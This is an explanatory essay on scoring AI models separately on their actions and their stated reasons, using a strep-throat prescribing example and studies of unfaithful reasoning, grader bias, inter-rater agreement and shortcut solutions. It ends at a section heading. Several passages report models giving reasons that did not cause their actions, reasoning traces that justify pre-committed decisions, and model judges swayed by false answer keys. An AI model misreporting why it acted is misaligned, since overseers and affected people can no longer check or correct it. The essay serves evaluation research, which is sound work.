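# When a model's action is right but its stated reason is wrong

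## Four combinations of action and reason

AI models now give medical advice, screen applications, write software and carry out tasks on a computer, and they usually give a reason for what they do. Either the action or the reason can be wrong while the other is right. For example, a model can recommend the right drug but justify it with a false claim, or make a good argument and then recommend the wrong drug. Anyone who relies on or reviews these decisions needs a way to judge the action and the reason separately.

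Suppose a patient has strep throat, and the chart records a severe allergy to penicillin. Amoxicillin belongs to the penicillin family and could kill this patient. Azithromycin is unrelated to penicillin. A doctor asks a model what to prescribe. The model might recommend azithromycin because of the allergy, or because the bacteria resist penicillin, which is false. Or it might recommend amoxicillin because it is a standard drug for this infection, which is true, or because it is unrelated to penicillin, which is false.

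| | Sound reason (true, and supports the action) | Reason that is not sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Right action** | Right for the right reason: azithromycin, because of the allergy | Right for the wrong reason: azithromycin, because streptococci "resist penicillin" |
| **Wrong action** | Wrong despite a sound reason: amoxicillin, because it is a standard drug for the infection | Wrong for a wrong reason: amoxicillin, because it is "not a penicillin" |

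Being right for the wrong reason is an old problem outside AI. Some American appeal courts quote a verse by Oliver Goldsmith about a tipsy coachman whose carriage gets home anyway. An action can also be wrong despite a sound reason, because reasons support actions to different degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses "pro tanto" for a reason that counts in favor of an action as far as it goes but that a stronger reason can defeat. For example, amoxicillin is a usual treatment, which counts in favor of prescribing it, but the allergy defeats that reason.

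All four combinations occur in practice. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, asked six models whether definitions from an international standard, some of them altered by the researchers, were correct. They then sorted 1,200 of the responses by hand into these four combinations. When Claude Opus 4.6 rightly accepted a genuine definition, its justification was wrong in 20% of the sampled cases. When GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode wrongly rejected a genuine definition, 62% of its sampled criticisms were accurate, but the model had applied a stricter standard than the profession does.

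### What can be wrong with a reason

People use "wrong reason" for at least three different faults. Separating them requires two more terms. The stated reason is the justification the model writes. The operative reason is the information or process that caused the action.

A stated reason can be false, like the claim that streptococci resist penicillin. Multiple-choice exams produce many false reasons, because a candidate can pick the right option while ruling out another on mistaken grounds. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) found that open models often did this on the Spanish examination for specialist medical training, although the count was inflated because the AI judge that graded their reasons misread some negatively worded questions.

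A stated reason can also be true and fail to support the action. "The infection is bacterial" is a good reason to prescribe an antibiotic, but not a reason to prefer azithromycin to amoxicillin. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) test for this fault by removing the final answer from a model's written reasoning, giving the rest to a human or AI reader, and checking whether that reader reaches the same answer. Their two-by-two table looks like the one above, but its columns record only whether the reasoning supports the answer, not whether it is true, so the same case can fall into a different box. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, prints two Qwen models' answers to a single question. The explanations are equally fluent, but one starts from a false anatomical premise that leads to the wrong option. Ovalle and colleagues would classify that answer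 as wrong but supported, while Ejaz and colleagues would classify it as wrong with wrong reasoning.

Finally, a stated reason can be true and support the action without having influenced it. Suppose the model writes "azithromycin, because of the penicillin allergy", but it recommended azithromycin because a line elsewhere in the file notes that the senior doctor likes it. Deleting the allergy from the chart leaves the recommendation unchanged, while deleting the line about the senior doctor changes it to amoxicillin. A stated reason is called faithful when it matches the reason that produced the action, so the stated reason here is sound but not faithful.

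Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a harmless example. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the company's Claude model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. That method is valid, but inside the model the researchers found one pathway that approximated the sum and another that worked out its last digit.

A false reason can also be faithful. Training might leave a model with the mistaken association that streptococci resist penicillin, and that association might lead it to answer "azithromycin". If the model then gives the association as its reason, it accurately explains a bad decision. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* gives human examples of both mismatches. Othello kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she has cheated on him. A government might tax sugary drinks because its members own shares in a low-sugar brand, but justify the tax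 by saying it would reduce child obesity. That would be a good reason for the tax, but not the one the government acted on.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate soundness from faithfulness less cleanly in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They list soundness among four marks of a faithful explanation, then add that it is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason wrongly. A paragraph later, they call the four marks jointly necessary. The claim that soundness is not strictly required is the useful one, because an auditor looking for a model's mistakes wants the explanation to show them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, had already asked researchers to distinguish faithfulness from other desirable properties of an explanation and to treat it as a matter of degree.

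A stated reason can be partly right, because a model often cites several facts at once. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini the case of a newborn with a cleft palate, a small jaw and a heart defect. The model diagnosed a genetic syndrome and cited five supporting concepts. They then removed the concepts from the question one at a time. The answer changed when they removed the heart defect but not when they removed the facial features. They conclude that the facial features played no part in the diagnosis. That conclusion may be premature, since a diagnosis based on several signs, each sufficient on its own, will survive the loss of any one of them.

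### Models, traces and agents

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, each piece depending on everything before it. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, adjusting the strength of its internal connections until its output improves, rather than writing rules for its answers. As a result, they understand little about the methods it learns. When a model explains itself, it generates the explanation the same way it generates any other text, rather than copying it from a record of what it did internally.

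Many current models write at length before they answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, or "chain of thought". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these models reasoning systems and illustrates them with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without reasoning answers "a sugar cube" and forces the clues to fit. A reasoning model considers a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, compares them, and chooses the coffee bean. Users often do not see the full trace, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all withhold the raw traces of their reasoning models, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. Users may therefore read a summary of the trace instead, and summarizing is another step that can make the stated reason inaccurate.

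An agent is a model with software that lets it use tools, such as a web browser, a memory or a payment system, and pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Its actions include tool calls as well as answers, so it may have spent money before anyone reads its reason for doing so.

An explanation that a user requests after the action cannot have caused it, though it may still describe the cause correctly. A reason in the trace comes before the action, so it could be the cause. But the action may already be determined before the model writes the reason. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of two small open models just before they began to reason. The classifier predicted whether the model would call a tool, scoring above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

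The researchers then pushed that internal activity toward the opposite decision. One of the models, asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, had originally declined. After the push, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Such a trace is an after-the-fact justification even though it comes before the action. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this kind of answer "pre-committed", and *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) adds that the text in between is often locally sound but does not affect the commitment. In the tool-calling experiment, early signals matched the decision at the end of the trace a little over 80% of the time, so the reasoning may have changed some outcomes.

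### Why examine the reason when the action was right

The patient who got azithromycin is fine whichever reason the model gave, but people examine the reason mostly for the sake of the next patient. A model that chose azithromycin because of the allergy will choose amoxicillin for someone without one, while a model that chose it on the premise that streptococci resist penicillin will keep withholding the standard drug from people who could safely take it. Bolla and colleagues compare this to a medical student who has memorized that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student scores well until a case depends on a subtle finding in the electrocardiogram. Writers on machine ethics draw a similar line between moral performance, which is getting the verdict right, and moral competence, which is getting it right based on the considerations that matter.

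*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a weakness appears in a model's output. Asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, a small Llama model correctly chose acetazolamide. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the model gave the same answer, and its reasoning was still about the acute illness. The reasoning is more telling than the unchanged answer, which is weak evidence by itself because two clinicians who reviewed a sample of such edits found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them.

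Another purpose of a stated reason is to let someone check the decision before acting on it. Xu and colleagues note that clinicians read a model's reasoning as evidence, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists auditability, legibility and human oversight among its ten principles for managing agents. A sound reason largely serves this purpose even if it is unfaithful. A doctor can look up the allergy in the chart, and the allergy justifies azithromycin whatever caused the model to pick it. Unfaithfulness is a problem when the checker is trying to repair the system. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist, classifies the cyclist as a road sign, and reports "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who trust the report would look for a fault in detection, although the fault is in classification.

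The person affected by a decision is also owed the correct reason for it. A patient who hears that streptococci resist penicillin goes home with a false belief and no warning about the amoxicillin in the bathroom cabinet. When a model rejects a loan application, the applicant can contest only the reason they receive. If the stated reason is income but the actual reason is a postcode, their appeal will address the wrong point.

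Predicting what a model will do in the next case depends on its operative reason, so the stated reason helps only to the extent that it is faithful. Checking a single decision depends mainly on whether the reason is sound. The person affected by the decision usually needs a reason that is both faithful and sound.

### The case for judging results alone

Some researchers think this attention to reasons is misplaced. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to talk about what models can do than to discount their abilities because of how they work. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who has studied models' reliance on shortcuts, gave an example that supports his view. AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, uses statistical associations that nobody fully understands, and biologists use it because its predictions hold up.

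People can also act correctly without being able to explain why. An experienced nurse may call for help because a child "looks wrong", and be right for years without being able to name the sign. Anthropic's researchers say that even neuroscientists do not know all the details of how their own brains work. Requiring a model to account faithfully for its actions would hold it to a standard that no doctor meets.

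There is also evidence that correct results mostly come with sound reasons. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored ten models on both their diagnoses and the clinical reasoning they gave in support, over 3,033 combinations of case and model. The two scores correlated at 0.85 and never differed by three points or more. If that held generally, you could mostly judge the reasoning by checking the diagnosis. The study also concludes that the models cannot be doing superficial pattern-matching, but this does not follow. The models wrote their reasoning to justify a diagnosis, and it is easy to write a good justification for a correct diagnosis after the fact. The correlation is evidence about whether the stated reasons were sound, but it does not show whether those reasons led the models to their diagnoses.

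The argument from results is strongest where someone can easily check every result, as with a computer-verified proof. It is weaker where the outcome arrives late or never, as with a patient who recovers but might have recovered on either drug. Mitchell thinks that whether correct results are enough depends on the use, and that in research one wants the right answer for the right reason in order to trust the system. The comparison with human intuition also overlooks that a language model nearly always produces a reason, in fluent prose, whether or not that reason had anything to do with the action. The nurse who cannot name the sign admits it, and her colleagues know they are relying on her record. AlphaFold produces no reasons that could be mistaken for evidence.

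## Scoring the action and the reason separately

Scoring a model's decision takes five steps. The evaluator first decides which actions would have been right, given what anyone could have known at the time, and then defines what counts as an error in the stated reason. Next, a grader who does not know whether the action was right or how it turned out scores the reason. A second grader scores it without seeing the first one's marks, and the evaluator measures how far the two agree. The reason is harder to score than the action because graders usually agree about whether an answer is correct but agree much less about what is wrong with an explanation.

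### The standard for the action

Suppose the strep patient has a penicillin allergy that nobody knows about. A model recommends amoxicillin, and the patient has a severe reaction. The recommendation was still right, because amoxicillin is a standard treatment and the record contained no reason to avoid it. Marking it wrong would be outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out. Experiments have found the same bias in doctors who review other doctors' care. The best protection is to list the acceptable actions from the record alone, before looking at the model's choice or the patient's outcome. There may be several, since more than one antibiotic would work.

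Test questions are scored against an answer key, and the keyed answer can depend on information the model wasn't given. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) tested twelve models on maths problems in eleven languages. One problem mentions dogs that each have "13 puppies with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations leave out the spots. The answer that follows from the Bengali text is 11%, while the key has 89%. All twelve models scored zero on the problem in both languages, although their answers were often right given the information they had.

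Answer keys can also be wrong. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions. They judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or physically defective. They also dropped questions with more than one defensible answer. For example, the key to a question about metal fatigue assumed 10 million load cycles, although 1 million is an equally standard choice, so a model could be marked wrong without making a mistake.

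### What counts as an error in the reason

Yeadon and colleagues kept 79 of the questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered all of them in numbered steps, producing 237 solutions. The researchers planted no errors, so the mistakes were the models' own. For each solution, graders recorded whether the final answer was correct and, separately, which step contained the first false claim.

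The false claim could concern the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier steps. It counted even if the model later corrected it or the answer did not depend on it. Abandoning an approach or leaving out a derivation did not count unless the model made a false claim along the way. The researchers asked for the first false claim rather than the most damaging one because deciding which mistake did the damage requires a further, less reliable judgment.

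Of the 237 solutions, 130 had a right answer and no error, 24 had a right answer and an error, and 83 had a wrong answer and an error. None paired a wrong action with a sound reason, as one would expect in physics problems where a valid derivation leads to a single answer.

The 24 right answers with an error were a mixed group:

- In eight, the error was in a line of reasoning that the model abandoned, or the model repaired it. One model claimed that a certain matrix had rank one, then calculated its true rank several steps later and reached the correct answer.
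- In seven, the error was in a side claim. One model misdescribed the phase of a wave when the question asked only for its amplitude.
- In seven, the model made a numerical or algebraic slip that did not affect the result. In one of these, a wrong factor appeared in both halves of a calculation and cancelled out.
- In two, the argument for the answer really failed. One question asked, in effect, whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model argued that the amplitude goes down and answered "down". The frequency does go down, but because the mute adds mass. The other question asked how many values in a set lie below 14. The model wrongly believed that two of them were identical. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, so the count came out right anyway.

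How common "right for the wrong reason" is therefore depends on which of these errors count:

| What counts as a wrong reason | Right answers that qualify | Share of all 154 right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Any false claim in the solution | 24 | 15.6% |
| As above, but not in abandoned or repaired reasoning | 16 | 10.4% |
| As above, and not in side claims | 9 | 5.8% |
| Only errors that break the argument for the answer | 2 | 1.3% |

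The right definition depends on what the score is for. The broadest suits a patient who reads the explanation and believes it, because any false claim in it can mislead them. The narrowest suits someone who wants to know whether a particular answer had a valid argument behind it. Predicting the next case calls for a definition somewhere in between. The wrong factor that cancelled out was harmless only because it appeared twice, and the same mistake would give a wrong answer in a problem where it appeared once. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, and Yeadon and colleagues present them only as illustrations.

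Even the broadest definition misses some bad reasons. A model that guesses the answer and writes a few true sentences around it has made no error under these rules. Finding such shortcut solutions requires a separate detector.

Other researchers are stricter about omissions. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) records the answer and the reasoning separately, and counts an unsupported derivation against the reasoning even when the answer is right. Most disagreements between its human and AI graders were about borderline cases, such as a correct setup with a key step missing. Experts also disagree about such cases. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), two examiners marked the same Thai bar exam answer and both accepted its conclusion. One objected that the reasoning left out Section 1023/1, the decisive provision. The other thought the reasoning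 relied on that section implicitly and was good enough. They disagreed about whether a lawyer has to name the section, which more careful reading would not have settled. Whoever writes the scoring guide should settle such questions before grading starts.

A scoring form should record separately the first false claim in the model's reason, whether the action still follows without that claim, and whether the remaining claims favor the action over the alternatives. If the model's only reason for choosing azithromycin is that streptococci resist penicillin, nothing supports the choice once that false claim is removed. If the model says only that the infection is bacterial, it hasn't given a reason to choose azithromycin over other antibiotics.

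### Hiding the answer from the grader

A right answer makes a bad reason harder to notice. Suppose a pupil solves (−8) − (−5) by writing that 8 minus 5 is 3, and there are negatives, so the answer is −3. The answer is right, but the same reasoning would also give −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the answer is 3.

In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) tested whether AI tutors notice when a pupil gives a right answer but holds a misconception. They used 20,964 real, expert-labelled responses from a maths platform. Only 343, or 1.6%, combined a right answer with a misconception. A small model they trained for the task recognized 98% of the misconceptions behind wrong answers but only 57% of those behind right ones. Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable model, caught 84% of the misconceptions behind right answers. But because these cases are rare, it also raised about 4.3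 false alarms for each real one. In 1,000 responses, it would catch about 13 of the 16 such misconceptions and wrongly flag nearly 60 other responses.

Two questions accounted for 71% of the misconceptions, because a common bad rule happened to give the right number. Imran and Bulathwela advise question writers to check for this and change the numbers. Someone testing a medical model can similarly choose cases where the suspected bad reason would lead to a different action, such as a strep patient with no allergy.

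Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to find the errors in the 237 physics solutions, first without the reference answer and then with it. The instructions warned that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step. When the final answer was wrong, knowing the reference answer raised the detection rate by 29.9 percentage points. When the final answer was right but the solution contained an error, there was no evidence of a gain. The detection rate changed by −8.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −19.6 to +3.0), so the data do not establish a decline either.

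The overall score hides this difference. It averages the share of flawed solutions that a reviewer flagged and the share of clean ones it passed, so guessing scores 0.5. Having the reference answer raised the reviewers' score from 0.637 to 0.796. This gain doesn't show that they judged the reasoning better, because a program that only compared the final answer with the key would have scored 0.888 while missing all 24 solutions that had a right answer but an error in the working. Among solutions with a right answer, the reviewers scored 0.586 without the reference answer and 0.597 with it. They could barely tell flawed reasoning from sound reasoning in either condition, although most of the errors they missed there did not affect the answer.

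The researchers then gave seven of the reviewers false reference answers, which they described as known to be correct. The solutions stayed the same, so any change in the verdict came from the supplied answer. This tested the reviewers' bias and does not show how well they would do with a reliable answer key.

In 82 solutions with a wrong final answer, the false key matched the solution's mistake. Reviewers flagged a share of these solutions that was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true key and 38.9 points lower than with no key. In 177 instances, a reviewer working without a key had correctly located the first error. With the false key, the reviewers passed 98 of these. Being a better reviewer did not prevent this. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the flawed solutions without a key and 19% with the false one.

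The bias also worked in the other direction. When the false key contradicted a clean solution, the share flagged rose by 0.580, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases the reviewer blamed a step in the middle of the working, where the graders had found no error. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) had already found that models given a false solution mark correct physics as wrong.

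Grading the reason separately is meant to provide evidence that the answer does not already supply. A grader who infers the quality of the reason from the answer loses that evidence and scores the answer twice. It is still reasonable to give weight to a reliable answer key, because a solution that ends in the right answer probably contains fewer errors.

### How models come to approve bad reasoning

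Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, studied the same weakness with 1,001 solutions to maths problems that had the right answer but flawed reasoning. They created the flaws deliberately by removing a necessary fact from the question, shuffling the steps, deleting an essential step, or replacing the working with a circular argument. Nine models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 meant no flaws.

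All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, but eight of them gave full marks to between 17% and 48% of the flawed solutions, and OpenAI's older o1 model did so for about 75%. Claude Fable 5 did best, catching 83.4%. A group of 195 people, tested on easier problems, solved 80.8% of them and caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions, so they were only slightly worse at grading than at solving.

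One problem involves 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The flawed solution says there are 20 trucks and cites a made-up "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", but doesn't derive the number. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. In its explanation, it credited the student with reasoning equivalent to the equation t + 2t = 60, which the student had not written, so it was grading an argument it had supplied itself.

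Sun and colleagues used four open models, whose internal activity they could change, to test whether the right answer was causing such verdicts. When a model had accepted a flawed solution, they replaced the model's internal activity at the final answer with the activity that a wrong answer produces. The reasoning in the solution stayed the same, but the models reversed their verdicts in 52% to 86% of cases. This is strong evidence that the answer influenced the models' judgment of the reasoning.

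The headline failure rates are harder to interpret because they depend on a strict definition of a flaw. Under the rules for the physics solutions, a deleted step is not an error unless something false follows from it. GPT-5.4 flagged one solution's out-of-order steps as "not ideal" but gave it full marks. Its instructions were to penalize disordered steps, so this was a grading failure, but a much milder one than accepting a circular argument. People also did little better than chance on solutions with a missing step.

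Finding an error and penalizing it are also separate skills. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes cases where a model judge named the student's key mistake but still gave too high a score. This is another reason to ask the judge to name the error as well as give a score.

Hiding everything from the grader can make it overrate the reasoning. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared the scores a model gave to proofs with and without a reference solution and marking scheme. Without them, the model overestimated the proof in over 60% of cases. A grader who cannot solve the problem may not know which steps matter. A marking scheme helps because it lists what a good argument needs, whereas a final answer alone helps mainly with checking the conclusion. Imran and Bulathwela also report early signs that reference reasoning helps models detect misconceptions behind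 right answers.

A compromise is to have reviewers grade without the answer, then show it to them and let them revise. Yeadon and colleagues tested this in another part of their experiment. The reviewers located the first error exactly in 41.8% of flawed solutions, compared with 26.1% when they never saw the answer and 37.9% when they had it from the start. But after seeing that the final answer was right, reviewers withdrew some correct objections, and did so more often than when the researchers simply asked them to reconsider. So the record should include both the blind verdict and the revised one.

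### Two graders and a measure of agreement

With one grader, there is no way to tell a flaw in the reason from a quirk of the grader. A second grader helps only if the two work independently. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined how earlier scores influence a model judge that can see them. In the setting used to test remedies, neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect. The simplest remedy is to hide the earlier score from the second grader.

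The percentage of cases on which two graders agree can be misleading, especially when flaws are rare. Suppose two graders each read the same 100 explanations and each flag 10 of them. They both flag 5 and both pass 85, so they agree on 90%. But if each had flagged 10 at random, they would still have agreed on about 82%: both would flag 1 (10% of 10%) and both would pass 81 (90% of 90%). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

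kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it can be negative. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as a common minimum for strong agreement and notes that many texts use 0.80. In its comparison of three model graders, one category had high percentage agreement but low kappa because the models had given nearly every answer the same label.

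Yeadon and colleagues compared two sets of labels for the physics solutions. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, and two AI models labelled all 237 through a structured debate. The two sets agreed on whether the answer was correct in 95.6% of cases, on whether there was an error in 79.3%, and on the exact step where the error occurred in 51.4%. Picking a step at random would have given 15.1%. The researchers do not report kappa for the presence of an error. If both sides flagged errors at the final rate of 45%, chance agreement would be about 50% and kappa about 0.58.

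An earlier trial with six human annotators showed a similar pattern, with 93.0% agreement on the answer, 85.9% on whether there was an error and 43.4% on the exact step. The annotators also rated each solution's coherence, but they chose the same rating 92% of the time, so the researchers dropped the coherence ratings.

These figures matter for the 24 solutions that had a right answer but contained an error. The physicists and the AI models disagreed on 42 solutions, including 16 of the 24, and the lead author decided those cases without seeing which side had proposed which label. GPT-5.5 also helped to label solutions, a third of which it had written. The reference answers were available during labelling, which Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge could have made subtle errors behind right answers easier to miss, so the true number may be higher than 24.

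Low agreement does not always mean that a judgment is hopelessly subjective. Beesetty had a model check whether other models' wrong solutions had identified a key detail and then dropped or misused it. Native speakers of the eleven languages judged the same solutions. Their agreement with the model had a kappa of 0.932 on whether the answer was correct, but 0.093 on whether the key detail had been identified and then dropped or misused. On that second judgment, they agreed with the model for 50.7% of the 142 wrong answers, compared with 45.7% expected by chance.

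Beesetty then recruited a second native speaker for each language. The two people agreed quite well, with a kappa of 0.659 on the cases where both gave a definite verdict. So people could apply the category, and the problem was with the model, which had been given different instructions with a broader definition. When Beesetty gave it the same instructions as the people, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636. But the people and the model were now working from the same example, so they may have shared an overly narrow reading of the category.

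The scoring form can also distort the results. Beesetty's original method gave each wrong answer a single label, although half showed evidence of more than one fault. The label depended on which fault the program checked for first, so the share of failures attributed to dropped details ranged from 26% to 76% depending on the order of the checks. A form that lets graders record several faults avoids this.

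Agreement also depends on the kind of writing. In their marking study, Yeadon and colleagues found that models ranked structured physics answers much as human markers did, but their rankings of essays were almost unrelated to the human ones. A reason for a medical or lending decision is usually a paragraph of prose, so agreement on it is likely to be lower than on structured physics answers.

Using the model that gave the reason as one of the graders is unwise, even if it saves money, because the model may not recognize flaws in its own explanation. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to answer questions correctly but give a wrong explanation. They then asked each model whether its own output had a right answer and wrong reasoning, and the models answered yes 79% of the time. When the explanation was supposed to be incomplete instead of wrong,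 the models recognized this only 46% of the time, slightly less than guessing would give. Some of these failures may have occurred because a model didn't produce the flaw it was asked for, not because it graded its output incorrectly.

A model that agrees with itself is not necessarily more reliable. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared these results, and those of other consistency tests, with a collection of medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. The more self-consistent models tended to repeat more of the mistakes. Within a single model, though, consistency on a topic did not predict how often it made mistakes on that topic. The study covered only ten models and included no experiment, so it cannot show that consistency causes mistakes, but it gives no reason to treat self-agreement as a sign of accuracy. Two separate graders can also share a blind spot, so they can apply the same standard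 and reach a high kappa even when the standard is wrong.

### What a reviewer should see, and in what order

Ideally, the person who sets the standard for the action is not the person who grades the reason. In the strep case, the order could be as follows:

1. One doctor sees the chart as it stood when the model made its recommendation, and writes down the acceptable drugs.
2. Another doctor sees the same chart and the model's stated reason, with the recommendation removed. This doctor checks each claim against the chart and medical references, marks the first false one, and notes which drug the remaining claims support.
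3. The second doctor then sees the recommendation and records whether the reason supports it. A third doctor does the same grading without seeing these marks.
4. After both graders have submitted their marks, they see the list of acceptable drugs and any marking scheme. They may revise, but the original marks stay on file.
5. The graders compare marks, calculate kappa over a batch of cases, and discuss the disagreements.

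Removing the recommendation is adapted from the test by Ovalle and colleagues, in which a reader tries to recover a model's answer from its reasoning. Even with the recommendation removed, a doctor who reads "severe penicillin allergy" in the chart will know that amoxicillin is wrong, and the reason will often reveal what the model recommended. Checking the claims one at a time still helps, because the doctor can judge whether streptococci resist penicillin without thinking about which drug the model chose.

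If only one reviewer is available, that person should still write down the acceptable actions before reading the model's explanation, because a persuasive explanation could influence the standard. The reviewer will then know the right answer while grading the reason, so it is worth sending a sample of cases to someone else, including some where the action was right.

Graders should consider what happened to the patient only after all the marks are final. If a patient with an unrecorded allergy reacted to amoxicillin, the clinic should find out why the allergy was missing from the chart, but the model's marks for the decision about amoxicillin should stay as they are.

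## How often right answers come with wrong reasons

Published rates of right answers with wrong reasons range from about 1% to over 40%, and much of that spread comes from how researchers count. Suppose a model writes 100 prescriptions, of which 80 are right. It gives an unsound reason for 8 of the right ones and for 12 of the 20 wrong ones. It was right for the wrong reason in 8% of all its prescriptions, or 10% of its right ones. A researcher who counts every unsound reason will report 20%, although most of those reasons came with a wrong prescription.

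The definition of a wrong reason matters just as much, as the range from 1.3% to 15.6% in the physics solutions showed.

### Shortcuts on science problems

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for right answers that a model had reached by guessing, searching or remembering when the problem called for a derivation. They asked three questions about each solution:

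1. Does the shortcut replace an essential step that the problem was meant to test? Guessing a minor intermediate value doesn't count.
2. Does it replace the ability that the problem tests, or use that ability in an unexpected way? A method can differ from the official solution and still be legitimate.
3. Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that the answer fits some of the conditions?

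Two of their chemistry examples show the difference. Both ask the model to identify a salt, and in both the model tries out candidate compounds, but only the second solution counts as a shortcut. In the first, the model derives an equation the metal's atomic mass must satisfy, then tries iron, checks every condition and rules out the rivals. In the second, it remembers thallium sulfate, sees that the metal content matches the 81% given in the question, and stops without checking thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), neither of which would have matched.

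Their main mathematics example is more debatable. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues call this a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. But a whole number has only one prime factorization, so six primes with the right product must be the answer. The model's reason was therefore sound, even though it avoided the intended method. Shortcuts like this are a problem for someone measuring mathematical skill, but not for a user who only needs the six primes.

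The researchers first had 21 PhD-level experts check 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for shortcuts, with one expert grading each solution. The experts found shortcuts in 45.9% of solutions in mathematics, 33.0% in chemistry and 26.5% in physics, or 35.2% overall. The researchers had deliberately included many solutions that an early version of their detector had flagged, so these figures are not estimates of how often the models take shortcuts.

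The experts' labels were then used to tune and test an automatic detector. In the final version, the same three models read a solution without the reference answer and vote on whether it contains a shortcut, but no model votes on its own work. The detector agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the solutions.

The researchers ran it on 3,528 solutions by eleven models to contest problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and on 603 solutions to easy textbook problems. It flagged 2.2% of solutions to the easy problems, 28.3% to the contest problems and 37.4% to Humanity's Last Exam. These percentages include solutions with wrong answers, even though the formal definition of a shortcut solution requires a right answer. Also, only strong models attempted the easy problems. When only the strongest current version of each model family is counted, the rates are 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%, which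 still rise with difficulty, but less steeply.

Among right answers alone, the detector flagged between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1), with the other nine models between 11.0% and 28.8%. Both extremes need some caution. GPT-4.1 is an old model included as a weak reference, and it solved only a tenth of the problems, so its figure is based on roughly 30 right answers. Gemini's figure may be low partly because it couldn't vote on its own solutions. Both of the other judges therefore had to agree before the detector flagged one, whereas two votes out of three were enough for most models.

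### One model's results in four cells

GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of the problems correctly. The detector flagged 22.0% of all its solutions, and 38.0% of its solutions were right and unflagged. The rest follows by subtraction:

| GPT-5.5, share of all solutions | No shortcut flagged | Shortcut flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 38.0% | 10.1% | 48.1% |
| **Wrong answer** | 40.0% | 11.9% | 51.9% |
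| **Total** | 78.0% | 22.0% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 took shortcuts in 22.0% of its solutions. Right answers that involved a shortcut made up 10.1% of all its solutions and 21.0% of its right answers (10.1 ÷ 48.1).

The detector looks only for shortcuts, so it misses other unsound reasoning. If a model derives its answer without a shortcut but makes an algebra mistake, its solution is counted among the 40.0% with a wrong answer and no shortcut. That figure therefore does not measure how often right reasons come with wrong answers.

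The 38.0% may also contain errors. Ren and colleagues had a model check the individual steps of 226 right answers for mistakes. It flagged 53.0% of the solutions without a shortcut and passed 14.7% of those with one. A shortcut such as a numerical search can pass because every step is correct, even though the problem asked for a derivation.

The table also shows why shortcuts are hard to notice from results alone. When GPT-5.5 took a shortcut, its answer was right 46% of the time (10.1 ÷ 22.0), compared with 49% when it didn't (38.0 ÷ 78.0). GPT-4.1's shortcuts led to a right answer only 7% of the time.

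### Correcting a rate for the detector's mistakes

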